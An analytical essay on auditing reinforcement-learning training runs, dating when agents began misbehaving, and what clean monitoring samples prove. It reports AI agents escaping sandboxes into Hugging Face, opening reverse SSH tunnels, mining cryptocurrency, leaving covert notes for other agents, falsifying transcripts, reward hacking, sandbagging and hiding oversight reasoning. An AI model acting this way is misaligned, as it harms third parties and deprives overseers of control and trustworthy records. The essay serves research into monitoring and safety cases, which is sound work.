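*Let It Flow* (2025) describes how Alibaba trained ROME, an agent model with 30 billion weights. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic probed the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The developers first suspected a configuration error or an intruder.

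The violations recurred at irregular intervals over several runs, so the developers compared the times of the alerts with their system telemetry and training traces. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code, and the model logs for those episodes contained the calls that had caused it. In one case, the agent had opened a reverse SSH tunnel, an outgoing connection that lets someone outside reach a machine behind a firewall. The developers also found that the agent had used training GPUs to mine cryptocurrency, although neither action was requested in any task prompt.

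A match in timing alone would have been weak evidence. If 1,000 episodes are running when an alert arrives and each spends a fifth of its time executing code, about 200 would be executing code at that moment by chance. This part of the account is convincing because the logged commands identify the episode responsible.

The developers don't say at which training step the violations began. They conclude that such behaviour can arise spontaneously during reinforcement learning. To show that reinforcement learning produced it, they would need to know how often the starting model did the same things on the same tasks, which they don't report. The starting model had already learned from many agent trajectories generated by other models, so the tendency may have come from those trajectories.

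ROME's main run was almost certainly asynchronous. Its training framework, ROLL, has an asynchronous mode, and the developers say they changed their learning algorithm because the plain version did worse in "industrial-scale asynchronous agentic training". According to *Part II* (2025), a paper on that mode, ROLL can resume interrupted answers under newer weights. But the alerts came from several runs, and *Let It Flow* doesn't give each run's settings.

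An investigator with a log of update times could look up which policy version ROLL had loaded when the agent issued a command. The time of the alert would be a poor substitute for the time of the command, because a mining program keeps running after the agent starts it. If updates arrive every ten minutes and the firewall detects the traffic an hour after the command, the version loaded at the time of the alert is six versions newer than the one that issued the command. ROLL measures a rollout's age from the version that started it, so a record kept only for training might contain no other version number.

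Whether training reinforced the behaviour is also unknown. ROME's reward is positive only when an episode passes all its unit tests. Every tool call in that episode then gets credit, but earlier calls get less. With a hypothetical discount of 0.95 per call, a tunnel opened 20 calls before the end would get 36% of the final reward. So training could have reinforced opening a tunnel that did nothing to solve the task, because the episode succeeded.

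The trainer may never have used those episodes, though. ROLL discards trajectories that are too old, and ROME's developers also filtered out those with repeated illegal tool calls or unreliable rewards. The firewall would still have recorded traffic from episodes that the trainer later dropped. *Let It Flow* doesn't report the rewards of the episodes behind the alerts or how many of them entered training.

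### The training behind the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking an internal cybersecurity test broke out of their sandboxes and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model caused most of the damage. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) links the model's behaviour to reinforcement learning runs the company began in May and June. OpenAI's technical report, published the same day, gives dates for the early events, most of which involve Artifactory, an internal server from which sandboxed agents could install software packages.

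| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 April | Agents write a file to Artifactory, the earliest such write that OpenAI has confirmed |
| 8 May | In a training run, an agent with an impossible spreadsheet task tries to reach the internet through Artifactory. It fails, but leaves a file behind |
| 12 May | An agent that lacks a protein database file leaves a note asking other agents to upload it |
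| 13 May | Other agents find such notes and begin to leave their own |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through Artifactory, partly with information from the notes |

The date of onset depends on which behaviour the investigator means. The first unrequested file came more than three weeks before the first note to other agents, and successful internet access came two weeks after that note. OpenAI's narrative starts on 8 May, and the first file, from April, appears only in a table at the end of the technical report. If OpenAI's statement that the research runs began in May and June is exact, the file predates them, and a different model or run probably produced it.

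The technical report is inconsistent about the note of 12 May. The narrative places it in a training run, but according to the table, the agent needed a file for its evaluation. This matters because a training rollout, unlike an ordinary evaluation, can change the model's weights.

These dates alone don't identify a run, because OpenAI was training several research models during those weeks. Identifying the policy version would also require each run's log of weight updates. OpenAI doesn't publish those logs or say whether the runs were asynchronous. It does say the agents that set up a new message board in July came from a model that had trained while the earlier board and internet access existed.

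### Searching old rollouts for misconduct

After the incident, OpenAI ran a retrospective chain-of-thought review, in which a current monitor checks the stored reasoning, actions and outputs of earlier rollouts. The review covered millions of training and evaluation rollouts. Before the review, OpenAI improved the monitor's ability to detect the kinds of behaviour seen in July.

The review found that out-of-bounds probing rose over part of one training run that contributed to the research model. The probing included searching for hidden files or evaluation code and inspecting network settings. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level overall, but more serious kinds, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

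Reviewing a run afterward has an advantage over monitoring it live, because the investigator can apply the same monitor to the whole run. The Beam developers' judge changed during training, so their counts lack this consistency.

Some hacks are easy to count afterwards because they leave recognisable text in the code. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga et al.) describes an earlier OpenAI training run in which the model learned to avoid unit tests, either by ending the program before all the tests had run or by raising an exception that skipped them. These two hacks spread to nearly every training environment, and the researchers could find them throughout the run with a string search. A monitor that read the chain of thought as well as the actions caught 95% of the cases found this way, compared with 60% for one that saw only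 actions and outputs. The rate of each hack fell quickly once staff had patched the environment.

Infrastructure probing leaves no such fixed text, so OpenAI had to rely on a model's judgement. This makes the rising rates harder to interpret, because a monitor's recall (the share of real cases it catches) can change during a run even if the monitor doesn't. In a separate experiment, Baker and colleagues found that an unchanged monitor's recall rose towards 100% as the agent wrote more openly about cheating. If an agent misbehaves in 10% of rollouts throughout a run, a rise in recall from 60% to 95% will raise the measured rate from 6% to 9.5%.

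If the monitor's recall starts at 60%, rising recall can inflate the measured rate by a factor of at most 1.67. Rising recall alone is therefore unlikely to explain a sharp rise like the one OpenAI found in serious communication, unless the monitor missed most early cases. OpenAI doesn't report recall for different stages of the run.

A change in the mix of tasks could also explain the increase in probing. OpenAI found that probing was most common when a tool or internet connection the agent expected was missing or broken. If more tasks were broken late in the run, probing could have increased without any change in the policy's tendencies. OpenAI could test this by running saved checkpoints on one fixed set of tasks. It has kept the affected family of checkpoints in restricted storage, but it doesn't say how many training steps they cover.

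OpenAI gives more evidence about reward than Alibaba does. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It got into the environment that held the original, copied the library, and earned a positive reward. Another agent had to make a social media post show a particular update time, although the site had no function for setting it. The agent gained administrator rights on its machine, changed the time, and also earned a positive reward.

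A positive reward doesn't always strengthen a behaviour, since under GRPO the advantage can still be zero. OpenAI says training reinforced the copying and the improvised communication, and the rising rates are consistent with that. But the company doesn't publish the advantages or the optimizer steps involved, and it says only that reinforcement "may have contributed" to the model's conduct in July. A rerun in which such behaviour earned no reward would be a stronger test.

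Stored transcripts may not record when each action happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the July attack, not the training before it. The outside investigators received about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Each had an approximate start and end time but no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated the missing times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Without action times, an investigator of a training run couldn't match commands to firewall alerts, as Alibaba did, or to weight updates.

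Most of the transcripts were also missing small pieces, often because a container had reset. To estimate how much was missing, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the agents' message board and searched the transcripts for the action that had posted each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The same test would work for training records whenever a second system, such as a package server, keeps its own log.

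The investigators had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. OpenAI's review of millions of rollouts also depended on models, so an auditor should ask for a random sample of the monitoring models' decisions and have people check them.

### Avalon-M1: auditing while training continues

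The company General Reasoning looked for reward hacking throughout a training run instead of waiting for an incident. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 120 billion weights that works as an organisation of up to nine agents. The model trained for 200 steps in 147 environments, each a family of tasks with its own tools and scoring.

The developers held an audit round every one to three days, and each round covered between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions. For every session, they extracted the tool results with their rewards, the errors, and the reason the session ended. They then ran four kinds of check:

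- rules that should hold in every session, such as having only one final result
- the share of sessions lost to technical failures
- signs of known hacks, such as commands that read the grader's files or downloads from code-hosting sites
- unusual scores, including large clusters of sessions with exactly the same score

They also examined the three best sessions in each environment, rebuilding each submitted program from the agents' edits and checking what it did. They confirmed each finding in the raw event logs before changing anything.

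The audits led to 305 fixes in the code of 114 environments. The most common hack-related problem was leaked answers, which the developers fixed in 60 environments. Some leaks came from feedback that named the hidden tests, and others from error messages. In 16 environments, the agents could earn much of the score by always giving the same answer. In a task to build a WebAssembly interpreter, for example, printing "error" every time earned 28.74 points, 75% of the best honest result, and 53 of 225 sessions had exactly that score.

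One agent built a table of answers instead of the C compiler the task required. It scored 1,247 points, against 289 for the best honest attempt. The environment tested submissions on altered copies of the programs to catch such tables, but the alterations were too superficial, and the table still gave the right answer for all 518 altered copies.

Agents also probed the platform itself in 25 environments. Some tried to kill the program that ran their commands, which ended their sessions. The developers found no case in which an agent obtained credentials.

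This is the fullest public account of what a model did during training, but it doesn't give the training step at which any of the hacks first appeared. The timing of the audit rounds allows only a rough estimate. The run began with 3,200 rollouts per step, in 200 groups of 16. If each session is one rollout, 10,000 sessions cover about three steps at that rate, and 100,000 cover about 31. An investigator would have to return to the individual records to find more precisely when a hack first appeared.

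Fixing an environment during a run makes it harder to tell when the agents began to hack. After the developers removed later commits from the code history in one environment, agents in 24 of 66 audited sessions downloaded the repository or the solution from GitHub. They may have learned to do this after the fix, or they may always have been willing to but had no need while the answer was in the code history. Environments also entered the run at different times, and the system sampled some more than others as training progressed. A rise in hacking across the whole run could therefore reflect a change in the mix of environments. An auditor should plot each environment separately and mark the date of every fix.

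Attributing a hack to one policy version would be difficult because the run was asynchronous, with no limit on staleness, and unfinished rollouts continued under the updated weights. The time limit for a rollout rose from two hours at the start to just over five at step 200. During each training phase, the engine moved its KV caches out of GPU memory, then reused them afterwards. If storage filled up, it dropped some caches and recomputed them later. This suggests that some rollouts continued with caches from older weights and others with fresh ones, depending on how full the storage was.

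Archiving the weights would also take a lot of storage. The 16-bit weights are randomly rounded from a 32-bit master copy, so a 16-bit weight can change even if its master value has barely moved. Successive versions probably differ in far more than the 1% of weights found in models with ordinary rounding, which would make an archive of differences larger. This is an inference from the training method, since Zarov and colleagues don't report how many weights changed.

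The sessions' scores show that training would have reinforced some hacks. Sessions that downloaded a repository or solution averaged 0.58, while the rest averaged 0.05. In a hypothetical group of 16 rollouts, with six at the higher score and ten at the lower, each of the six would get an advantage of about +1.29 and each of the ten about −0.77. Every agent in an organisation receives the same advantage, so if one agent downloads the answer while another honestly writes documentation, training reinforces both.

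### Dating the onset of a behaviour

In an asynchronous run, the date an investigator gives for the start of a behavior also depends on how they number the rollouts. Suppose a model starts editing its tests at version 200 and does so in 10% of rollouts from then on. For simplicity, each rollout comes from a single version. Half of the rollouts reach the trainer with a lag of two versions, 30% with a lag of four and 20% with a lag of eight.

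Step 203 starts from version 202, so its rollouts with a lag of two come from version 200. The edits reach the trainer as follows.

| Trainer step | Versions that generated the batch | Share from version 200 or later | Rollouts with edited tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 202 | 199, 197, 193 | 0% | 0% |
| 203 | 200, 198, 194 | 50% | 5% |
| 205 | 202, 200, 196 | 80% | 8% |
| 209 | 206, 204, 200 | 100% | 10% |

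The behaviour jumps suddenly at version 200 when plotted by sampling version, but when plotted by trainer step it first appears at step 203 and seems to spread gradually until step 209. If only the slowest rollouts contain edits, nothing appears in the trainer-step plot until step 209.

This error can lead an investigator to the wrong cause. Someone who sees the first test edit at step 209 may examine steps 201 to 208, but version 200 produced that edit, so later updates can't explain it. If the developer introduced a new reward at step 205, the reward would look responsible in the plot, even though version 200 was already editing tests before the change.

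Actions are also harder to date when a rollout spans several policy versions. Suppose a rollout starts under version 196, edits the tests under version 200, finishes under version 203 and enters training at step 205. Labeling the rollout by its starting version dates the edit four versions too early, and plotting it by trainer step dates the edit five too late. The investigator should date the edit by the version that sampled it, and separately date any plan for the edit that appears in the chain of thought.

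The first known instance may also come long before any change in the policy. If the starting model edits tests once in 5,000 rollouts and each version generates 500, the first ten versions have a 63% chance of producing at least one edit, even if training has not affected the behaviour. An investigator should so report both the first known instance and the first version whose rate clearly exceeds the starting model's. In the invented run, finding no edits in 500 rollouts from version 199 would put that version's rate below about 0.6% with 95% confidence. About 50 edits in 500 rollouts from version 200 would then be strong evidence of a change.

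A plot by sampling version can also include rollouts that the trainer discarded, which have no training step at all.

### Why the worst rollouts may be the hardest to attribute

OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the unauthorised message board when they could use more reasoning effort or when their tasks were difficult. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as any other task.

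Long rollouts also span the most weight updates. If an update arrives every ten minutes, a 20-minute rollout can contain tokens from up to three policy versions, and a three-hour rollout from up to 19. The rollouts of most interest to an investigator may therefore be the hardest to attribute to a policy version.

This is an inference, because OpenAI measured the effect of reasoning effort in evaluations, not in training. Part of the effect may arise because an agent that works longer has more time to find a message board. The reason makes little difference for attribution, because if misconduct tends to happen late in long rollouts, it will tend to happen after several updates. A developer can check this by comparing the number of policy versions in flagged rollouts with the number in unflagged rollouts from the same tasks.

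Finishing each rollout under one version, as DORA does, would remove this difficulty. Long rollouts would still reach the trainer after a delay, so the developer would still have to date behaviour by the version that sampled it.

### Who writes the record

METR found that agents in the July evaluations had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined, while OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors saw. An investigator therefore can't treat an agent's own account of its actions as evidence of what happened, so the infrastructure has to record events from outside the machine the agent controls.

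Alibaba's case shows the value of monitoring from outside the sandbox, because the first warning came from a firewall there. Zarov and colleagues do this more systematically. Their agents have administrator rights inside the sandbox and could replace almost any file there, including the tools that check for tampering, so the developers log every tool call outside it. The server in front of the model records the exact tokens and their probabilities, and the software that runs the agents never handles either.

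Log storage needs protection too. Agents had gained administrator access to parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure by 19 July, the day before the company copied the message board for investigators. METR thought it unlikely that agents had altered the board's contents, but couldn't rule it out. A developer can reduce this risk by immediately sending each log entry to storage where the training machines can add entries but not change existing ones. Investigators can also compare independent logs to find missing entries. If the inference engine served 31 requests for a rollout and the transcript contains 30, a turn is missing.

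## What may be claimed about a training run

Developers use training records to argue that a model is safe. A process claim describes how the developer ran the training, for example that the graders never saw the model's chain of thought. A behaviour claim describes what the model did during training, for example that it edited the tests in fewer than one rollout in 1,000. A claim about the released model is a prediction, for example that it will rarely edit its customers' tests.

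Mixing policy versions affects some of these claims more than others. A process claim is about the reward code and its inputs, so its truth doesn't depend on which version generated a rollout. A behaviour claim about the whole run requires a fair sample and a reliable monitor. The prediction is about one set of weights, which may have generated none of the rollouts in the log.

### From the training log to the released model

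*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. Aerospace, nuclear and car companies have long used them. Writing an argument this way makes it easier to see which premise a piece of evidence supports.

Suppose a monitor finds no edited tests in a sample of training rollouts, and the developer concludes that the released model will rarely edit tests. This conclusion depends on at least the five premises below. The list and the last column are inferences from how training works.

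| Premise | How it can fail | Effect of version mixing |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor checked a fair sample | It skipped some tasks or the discarded rollouts | Staleness limits remove long rollouts from the training data |
| It would have recognised the behaviour | The model hides its reasoning, or the hack is new | Small, unless recall changes between versions |
| Earlier versions behave like the final one | Training strengthens the behaviour late in the run | Large, because the newest versions contribute the fewest rollouts |
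| The developer releases that final version | More training follows, or the developer picks another checkpoint | None |
| The model behaves in use as it did in training | Customers set different tasks, or the model recognises tests | In use one version writes everything, so mixed rollouts have no counterpart |

Some of these problems also arise in synchronous runs, where each version still generates only a small part of the log.

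The premise that a monitor recognises cheating often depends on a claim about the training process. Many monitors read the chain of thought, and if graders have penalised incriminating reasoning, a model may learn to leave it out and cheat anyway. The monitor would then count fewer cases while the cheating continued.

### Accidental grading at OpenAI

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, has reviewed a case in which OpenAI's graders saw chains of thought. The graders were language models that scored rollouts, and their scores influenced the rewards. According to *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, OpenAI built a system to detect automatically when graders had seen chains of thought, scanned its past training runs, and found that this had happened in the training of several recent models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected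 grader had scored 1.5% of the rollouts.

OpenAI investigated whether this had made the models' reasoning less useful to monitors. Graders that could see the chain of thought agreed with graders that could not about as often as two graders without access to it agreed with each other when given slightly different prompts. A score for monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from what the model writes, stayed fairly constant over the affected stages. OpenAI also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, presumably with the error corrected, and the score was unaffected. It did not rerun the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

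Redwood mostly agrees with OpenAI that the damage was probably small, and says the evidence removes about 80% of the concern that the news had caused. It still thinks these tests could miss an effect. It guesses that two blind graders with different prompts might disagree on 3% of rollouts, which would make the comparison too coarse to detect a chain of thought that changed the score in 1% of cases.

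An effect that small could still matter because the training runs are so large. Redwood supposes that the run used ten trillion tokens. If the affected grader scored 1.5% of them and the chain of thought changed 1% of its scores, the altered rewards would cover 1.5 billion tokens. Redwood thinks this could be more training than in almost all published research on how quickly such pressure damages monitorability. OpenAI knows the true size of the run but treats it as commercially sensitive.

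Redwood also describes a narrower possibility, in which the model mentions power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected rollouts and gets a worse score only in those. That would be 15 rollouts per million (Redwood's post gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of a multiplication error). The model could learn to stop mentioning such goals without any change in its monitorability score. Redwood puts the chance that the training suppressed this kind of evidence at roughly 3%.

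OpenAI tested how much grading it takes to change a chain of thought. All but one of its experiments involved more affected samples than any released model had. Redwood finds the experiments convincing for the properties OpenAI tested, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, but a rare admission of a misaligned goal might respond differently to training.

How far an outsider should accept the conclusion depends on how much they trust OpenAI. Redwood finds the company's account very reasonable if the missing facts favour the company, but "absolutely not convincing" if it selected its evidence to reassure readers. Redwood suggests that it would be more informative to take the average difference between the rewards from graders that see the chain of thought and graders that don't, and divide it by the standard deviation of reward. GRPO scales rewards in a similar way, so the result would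 show roughly how much of the advantage came from the chain of thought. An auditor could compute it from archived rollouts and the old reward code.

### Repeated exposure at Anthropic

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* collects similar errors that Anthropic has disclosed. In its risk update for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that the reward function had received the chain of thought in about 8% of training episodes. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error in the training of Opus 4.6 affected less than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Graders also saw the reasoning of Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had not clearly decided whether to avoid this.

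Redwood's main criticism is that Anthropic should have changed its procedures after noticing the first technical error. It argues that someone who knew what to look for would probably have found the larger error by reading 100 random inputs to the reward function. The arithmetic supports this. If 8% of inputs contain a chain of thought, the chance that 100 random ones contain none is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. Redwood estimates that noticing the error would have taken a few hours and that building a fairly reliable check would have taken a couple of weeks, though it calls its account of what went wrong speculative.

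The smaller error would have been much harder to find. If it affected 0.01% of inputs, a random sample of 100 would have had only a 1% chance of including an affected one, and a 95% chance would have required a sample of about 30,000. Redwood suggests concentrating some checks on especially influential parts of training, such as the end. If all the affected inputs fell in the last hundredth of the run, they would make up 1% of the inputs there, and a random sample of 300 from that part would have a 95% chance of including one.

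Redwood also proposes an automatic test in which the developer changes only the chain of thought in a logged rollout, scores it again, and checks whether the reward changes by more than its normal variation. This could catch indirect exposure that a reader would miss, such as when the reward code passes a summary of the reasoning to the grader.

In an asynchronous run, exposure to a scoring error can continue after the code is corrected. If the system allows a lag of four versions, rollouts scored just before the correction can still enter training several steps later. A developer who claims that exposure ended at a certain point should therefore name the last optimizer step that used an affected rollout. The error also influences the weights of every version after the first affected step.

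A true claim about the training process may still give little assurance about the chain of thought. Redwood notes that training on outputs alone can change how a model reasons, and that developers sometimes train new models on text from older ones. A developer could truthfully say that no grader saw the reasoning in its latest run, even if the model was trained on text from an older model whose reasoning graders did see.

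How much an error matters also depends on how heavily the safety argument relies on the process claim. Anthropic's risk report relied little on monitorable reasoning, so Redwood considers the direct harm limited and worries more about what the errors imply for later, riskier models. In the same post, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its chains of thought free of such pressure. OpenAI made its own disclosure later, so even specialists outside a company can't reliably tell whether a process claim is true.

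### What a clean sample proves

A training run may still have a small rate of misbehaviour even if a sample of its rollouts contains no detected cases. If each rollout independently has a probability p of containing an edited test, the chance that n rollouts contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. When n is large, this limit is about 3/n.

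Suppose a run generates rollouts from 1,000 policy versions. The developer uses a monitor to check 30 rollouts from each version, 30,000 in total, and it detects no edited tests.

| Rollouts | Number checked | 95% upper limit on the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Whole run | 30,000 | 0.01% |
| Last 20 versions together | 600 | 0.5% |
| Any one version | 30 | 9.5% |

The limit for the whole run applies to the average over all versions, which can hide a late change. If the model never edits tests until the last 20 versions and then does so in 0.4% of rollouts, the average is 0.008%, and the sample would have a 9% chance of containing no test edits. The developer's claim about the run would be correct even though the last 20 versions edited tests at 50 times the average rate.

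The developer can improve the evidence about the last versions without checking more rollouts. If it takes 3,000 of its 30,000 rollouts from the last 20 versions, the combined upper limit for those versions falls to 0.1%. The remaining 27,000 still give an upper limit of about 0.011% on the average for the rest of the run.

Checking every rollout removes sampling error from claims about what happened in the run, but not from claims about how a policy version tends to behave. A version that edited no tests in its 512 rollouts could still edit them in up to 0.6% of attempts.

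Imperfect recall widens all these limits. With 60% recall, the upper limit on the true rate after no detections in 30,000 rollouts is 0.017% instead of 0.01%. The adjustment is easy if the developer knows the recall, but recall on past hacks may be a poor guide to recall on a new one.

Rollouts for the same prompt are also not independent. GRPO may generate eight per prompt, and if one finds an unprotected test file, the others probably will too. In the extreme case where all eight cheat or none do, 30,000 rollouts amount to 3,750 independent observations, and the limit for the whole run rises to 0.08%.

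Mixed-version rollouts make the limit for a single version harder to interpret. If every rollout spans three versions, about 90 sampled rollouts contain tokens from each version, but that version generated, on average, only a third of each rollout. Counting all 90 as its attempts would overstate the evidence, since it may have had no opportunity to edit the tests in many of them. The limit for the whole run is unaffected, because it describes rollouts as the system generated them.

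### The final checkpoint

The last optimizer step creates a policy version that generates no training data. In a synchronous run of 1,000 steps, for example, version 999 generates the last batch, and step 1,000 uses that batch to produce version 1,000. The training log therefore contains no rollouts from the final checkpoint.

Lag also reduces the evidence from the versions just before the final one. In the earlier dating example, half the rollouts lag by two versions, 30% by four and 20% by eight. The last training step starts from version 999, so its rollouts come from versions 997, 995 and 991, and versions 998 and 999 contribute nothing to the training data. At the same sampling rate as before, the last five versions would provide 54 checked rollouts instead of 150, and their combined upper limit would rise from 2% to 5.4%. The developer can recover some of the missing rollouts if it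 archives those that were finished or in progress when training stopped.

The released model may also differ from the last checkpoint of this kind of training. A March 2026 study by OpenAI compared a late checkpoint from part of o3's training with the deployed version, which had undergone further training, including alignment training. In one test, the model learned that a high score on a set of questions would block its deployment. The late checkpoint took misaligned actions, such as deliberately answering badly, in 1.7% of samples, compared with 10.8% for the deployed version. In another test, the prompt pushed the model hard towards a goal that honest records would endanger, and the rate of misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Because the later training was associated with a rise in one kind of misconduct and a fall in another, an auditor can't estimate the released model's rates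 by adjusting those in the training log by one general factor.

The study also shows that a low rate of cheating in training may reveal little about a model's behaviour in other situations. The rate of successful reward hacking across the training environments stayed very low during the same part of the run in which the model behaved badly in several alignment tests. Those tests were designed to provoke misconduct, so the rates of misconduct in them don't predict how often it would occur in everyday use.

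Reading the model's reasoning would not have settled the matter either. During this training, the model increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be grading or overseeing it, and the researchers noticed only after extensive manual review. A keyword monitor designed around early versions of the model could have missed much of this reasoning in late ones. In the record-keeping test, reasoning about oversight and rewards also fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7% after the later training, and the researchers could not yet tell whether the model had stopped thinking that way or only stopped writing it down.

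The final checkpoint therefore needs its own evaluation. If 3,000 new rollouts contain no edited tests, the upper limit on the rate of test editing is 0.1% at 95% confidence. For a 32-billion-parameter model, generating these rollouts at 24,000 tokens each would take only about 17 hours on one H100. The evaluation should use the released weights, with the same number format and inference engine settings that customers will get.

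An evaluation can still miss behaviour that appears only in longer or less familiar tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model with several failures that evaluations before deployment had missed. The model was told to post its results only to Slack, but it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up at that point. OpenAI paused access, turned the observed failures into new tests and added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory.

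### When neighbouring versions count as evidence

A developer may reasonably reply that the training log is some evidence about the final checkpoint, because version 999 is nearly the same model as version 1,000. The strength of that evidence depends on how fast the behaviour can change.

Suppose the rate of a behaviour can grow by at most a proportion d from one version to the next. If the final version's rate is p, the version k steps earlier must have had a rate of at least p / (1 + d)ᵏ. With n rollouts checked per version, the expected number of cases in a long run is at least

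n·p × [1/(1 + d) + 1/(1 + d)² + …] = n·p / d

Finding none makes an expected number above 3 implausible at 95% confidence, so

p ≤ 3d / n

With 30 rollouts per version, the upper limit for the final checkpoint is 1% if growth is at most 10% per version, and 0.1% if growth is at most 1% per version. Both are far lower than the 9.5% limit from 30 rollouts of a single version, but well above the 0.01% limit on the average for the run. The formula assumes every version is equally well sampled, so the lag at the end of a run would raise the limit somewhat.

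A value for d is hard to justify. Low KL divergence between neighbouring versions isn't enough to justify one, because a small average difference can include a large change in one decision. Even growth of 10% per version multiplies a rate by 6.7 over 20 versions, and a newly discovered hack that earns high rewards might spread much faster.

A developer can estimate d by running several saved checkpoints on the same tasks. If the behaviour is too rare to measure this way, the developer can start each checkpoint from a situation in which it is common, such as a rollout that already contains a plan to edit the tests. In the earlier resampling example, which used invented figures, the rate after the plan rose from 46% to 58% between two neighbouring versions, a relative increase of 26%. Setting d to 26% gives a limit of 2.6%. This is a rough check, because the behaviour may grow at a different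 rate in ordinary tasks.

Pooling rollouts from several policy versions is easiest to defend over a stretch of training in which the tasks, reward code, learning rate and sampling settings stayed the same, and checkpoints from the beginning, middle and end behave alike on fixed tests. Rollouts produced after a change in the reward or a restart from an older checkpoint should go in a new pool. These conditions aren't needed when the claim is only about how often something happened in the whole run and the sample is random.

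### Monitoring commitments and safety cases

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI greatly extended its monitoring of training. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the earlier monitoring did not cover every training run that used tools. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Small classifiers check the model's internal activity at every sampled token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the actions, the available reasoning and the full sequence of events. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors.

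The classifiers' recall may vary between policy versions because the classifiers read internal activity, which training keeps changing. The developer could test for this by running the classifiers on known examples of misconduct, using activity computed by checkpoints from different parts of the run.

OpenAI set out its safeguards in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. During research, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because alignment alone can't yet be trusted to prevent harm, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI monitors all frontier inference at this stage and assesses monitorability both during training and before release. A model must pass a safety review before staff use it outside the isolated environment, and another before public release. Continuing to train a model can therefore require weaker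 evidence of alignment than releasing it.

Monitoring also takes time to affect a run. According to 日本時事新聞, an agent in training used a flaw in the network configuration on 20 September to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system noticed within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. A trainer that produces a new policy version every ten minutes would produce 15 in that time. A developer responding to such an incident should find out whether the trainer used the rollout during the delay.

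OpenAI also wants a written argument before training continues. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run goes on. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration, since developers can't yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, lists several of the guidelines:

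- The developer stores transcripts from training, evaluation and internal use in a form that nobody can alter.
- Another member of staff writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the safety case, and the training team has to answer it.
- Each senior leader who reviews the case can veto the run.
- Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

In a run with mixed versions, a developer might evaluate the current checkpoint at each of these reviews and use the monitoring records to cover the interval since the last one. With a review every 100 versions and 3,000 test rollouts each time, a 1,000-step run of the 32-billion-weight model would need about 170 H100-hours of testing. The developer could then state in the safety case which checkpoints it had tested and how it had monitored the versions between them.

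Under another guideline, developers should track where a misaligned model's outputs go. According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (杨, 2026), the training process should make it easy to identify every later use of such a model, so that staff can remove the effects if necessary. When the misbehaviour develops gradually, the misaligned model is a range of policy versions. The developer would have to choose where the range begins and then trace every rollout that contains tokens from it, including any that later became training data for another model.

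For claims about released models, OpenAI also relies on separate tests. Its *How we measure alignment* (2026) distinguishes monitoring during training from fixed evaluations, simulated deployment and adversarial auditing, in which testers search for misconduct. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, describes a simulation with more than 54,000 internal programming tasks. In that simulation, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. A later revision added a warning that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

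According to the same report, Astra is less monitorable than Sol. It can control its chain of thought better and is less likely to write down incriminating information. If the flags depend partly on the chain of thought, some of the drop in flags could come from lower recall. For example, if recall fell from 90% to 70%, a 50% drop in flags would mean the true rate had fallen by only 36%.

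## How an outsider could check the records

Claims about a training run rest on records that the developer keeps about itself. An outsider has to check that these records are complete, unaltered and accurate. They are complete if nothing is missing, including the rollouts that the trainer discarded. They are unaltered if nobody has changed them since the events they cover, and accurate if they describe the computation that actually ran. Each property can fail alone. For example, if the model edited the tests in a hypothetical rollout, a developer could leave that rollout out of the log, later change its recorded reward from 1 to 0, or write "version 119" from the start although the engine ran version 120.

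No single check covers all three. The entries below are inferences from how each check works.

| Check | Complete? | Unaltered? | Accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain, with the latest hash held outside the company | No | Yes, once the hash has left | No |
| Repeating recorded actions in the environment | No | If the edit changes a result | For the environment, not the model |
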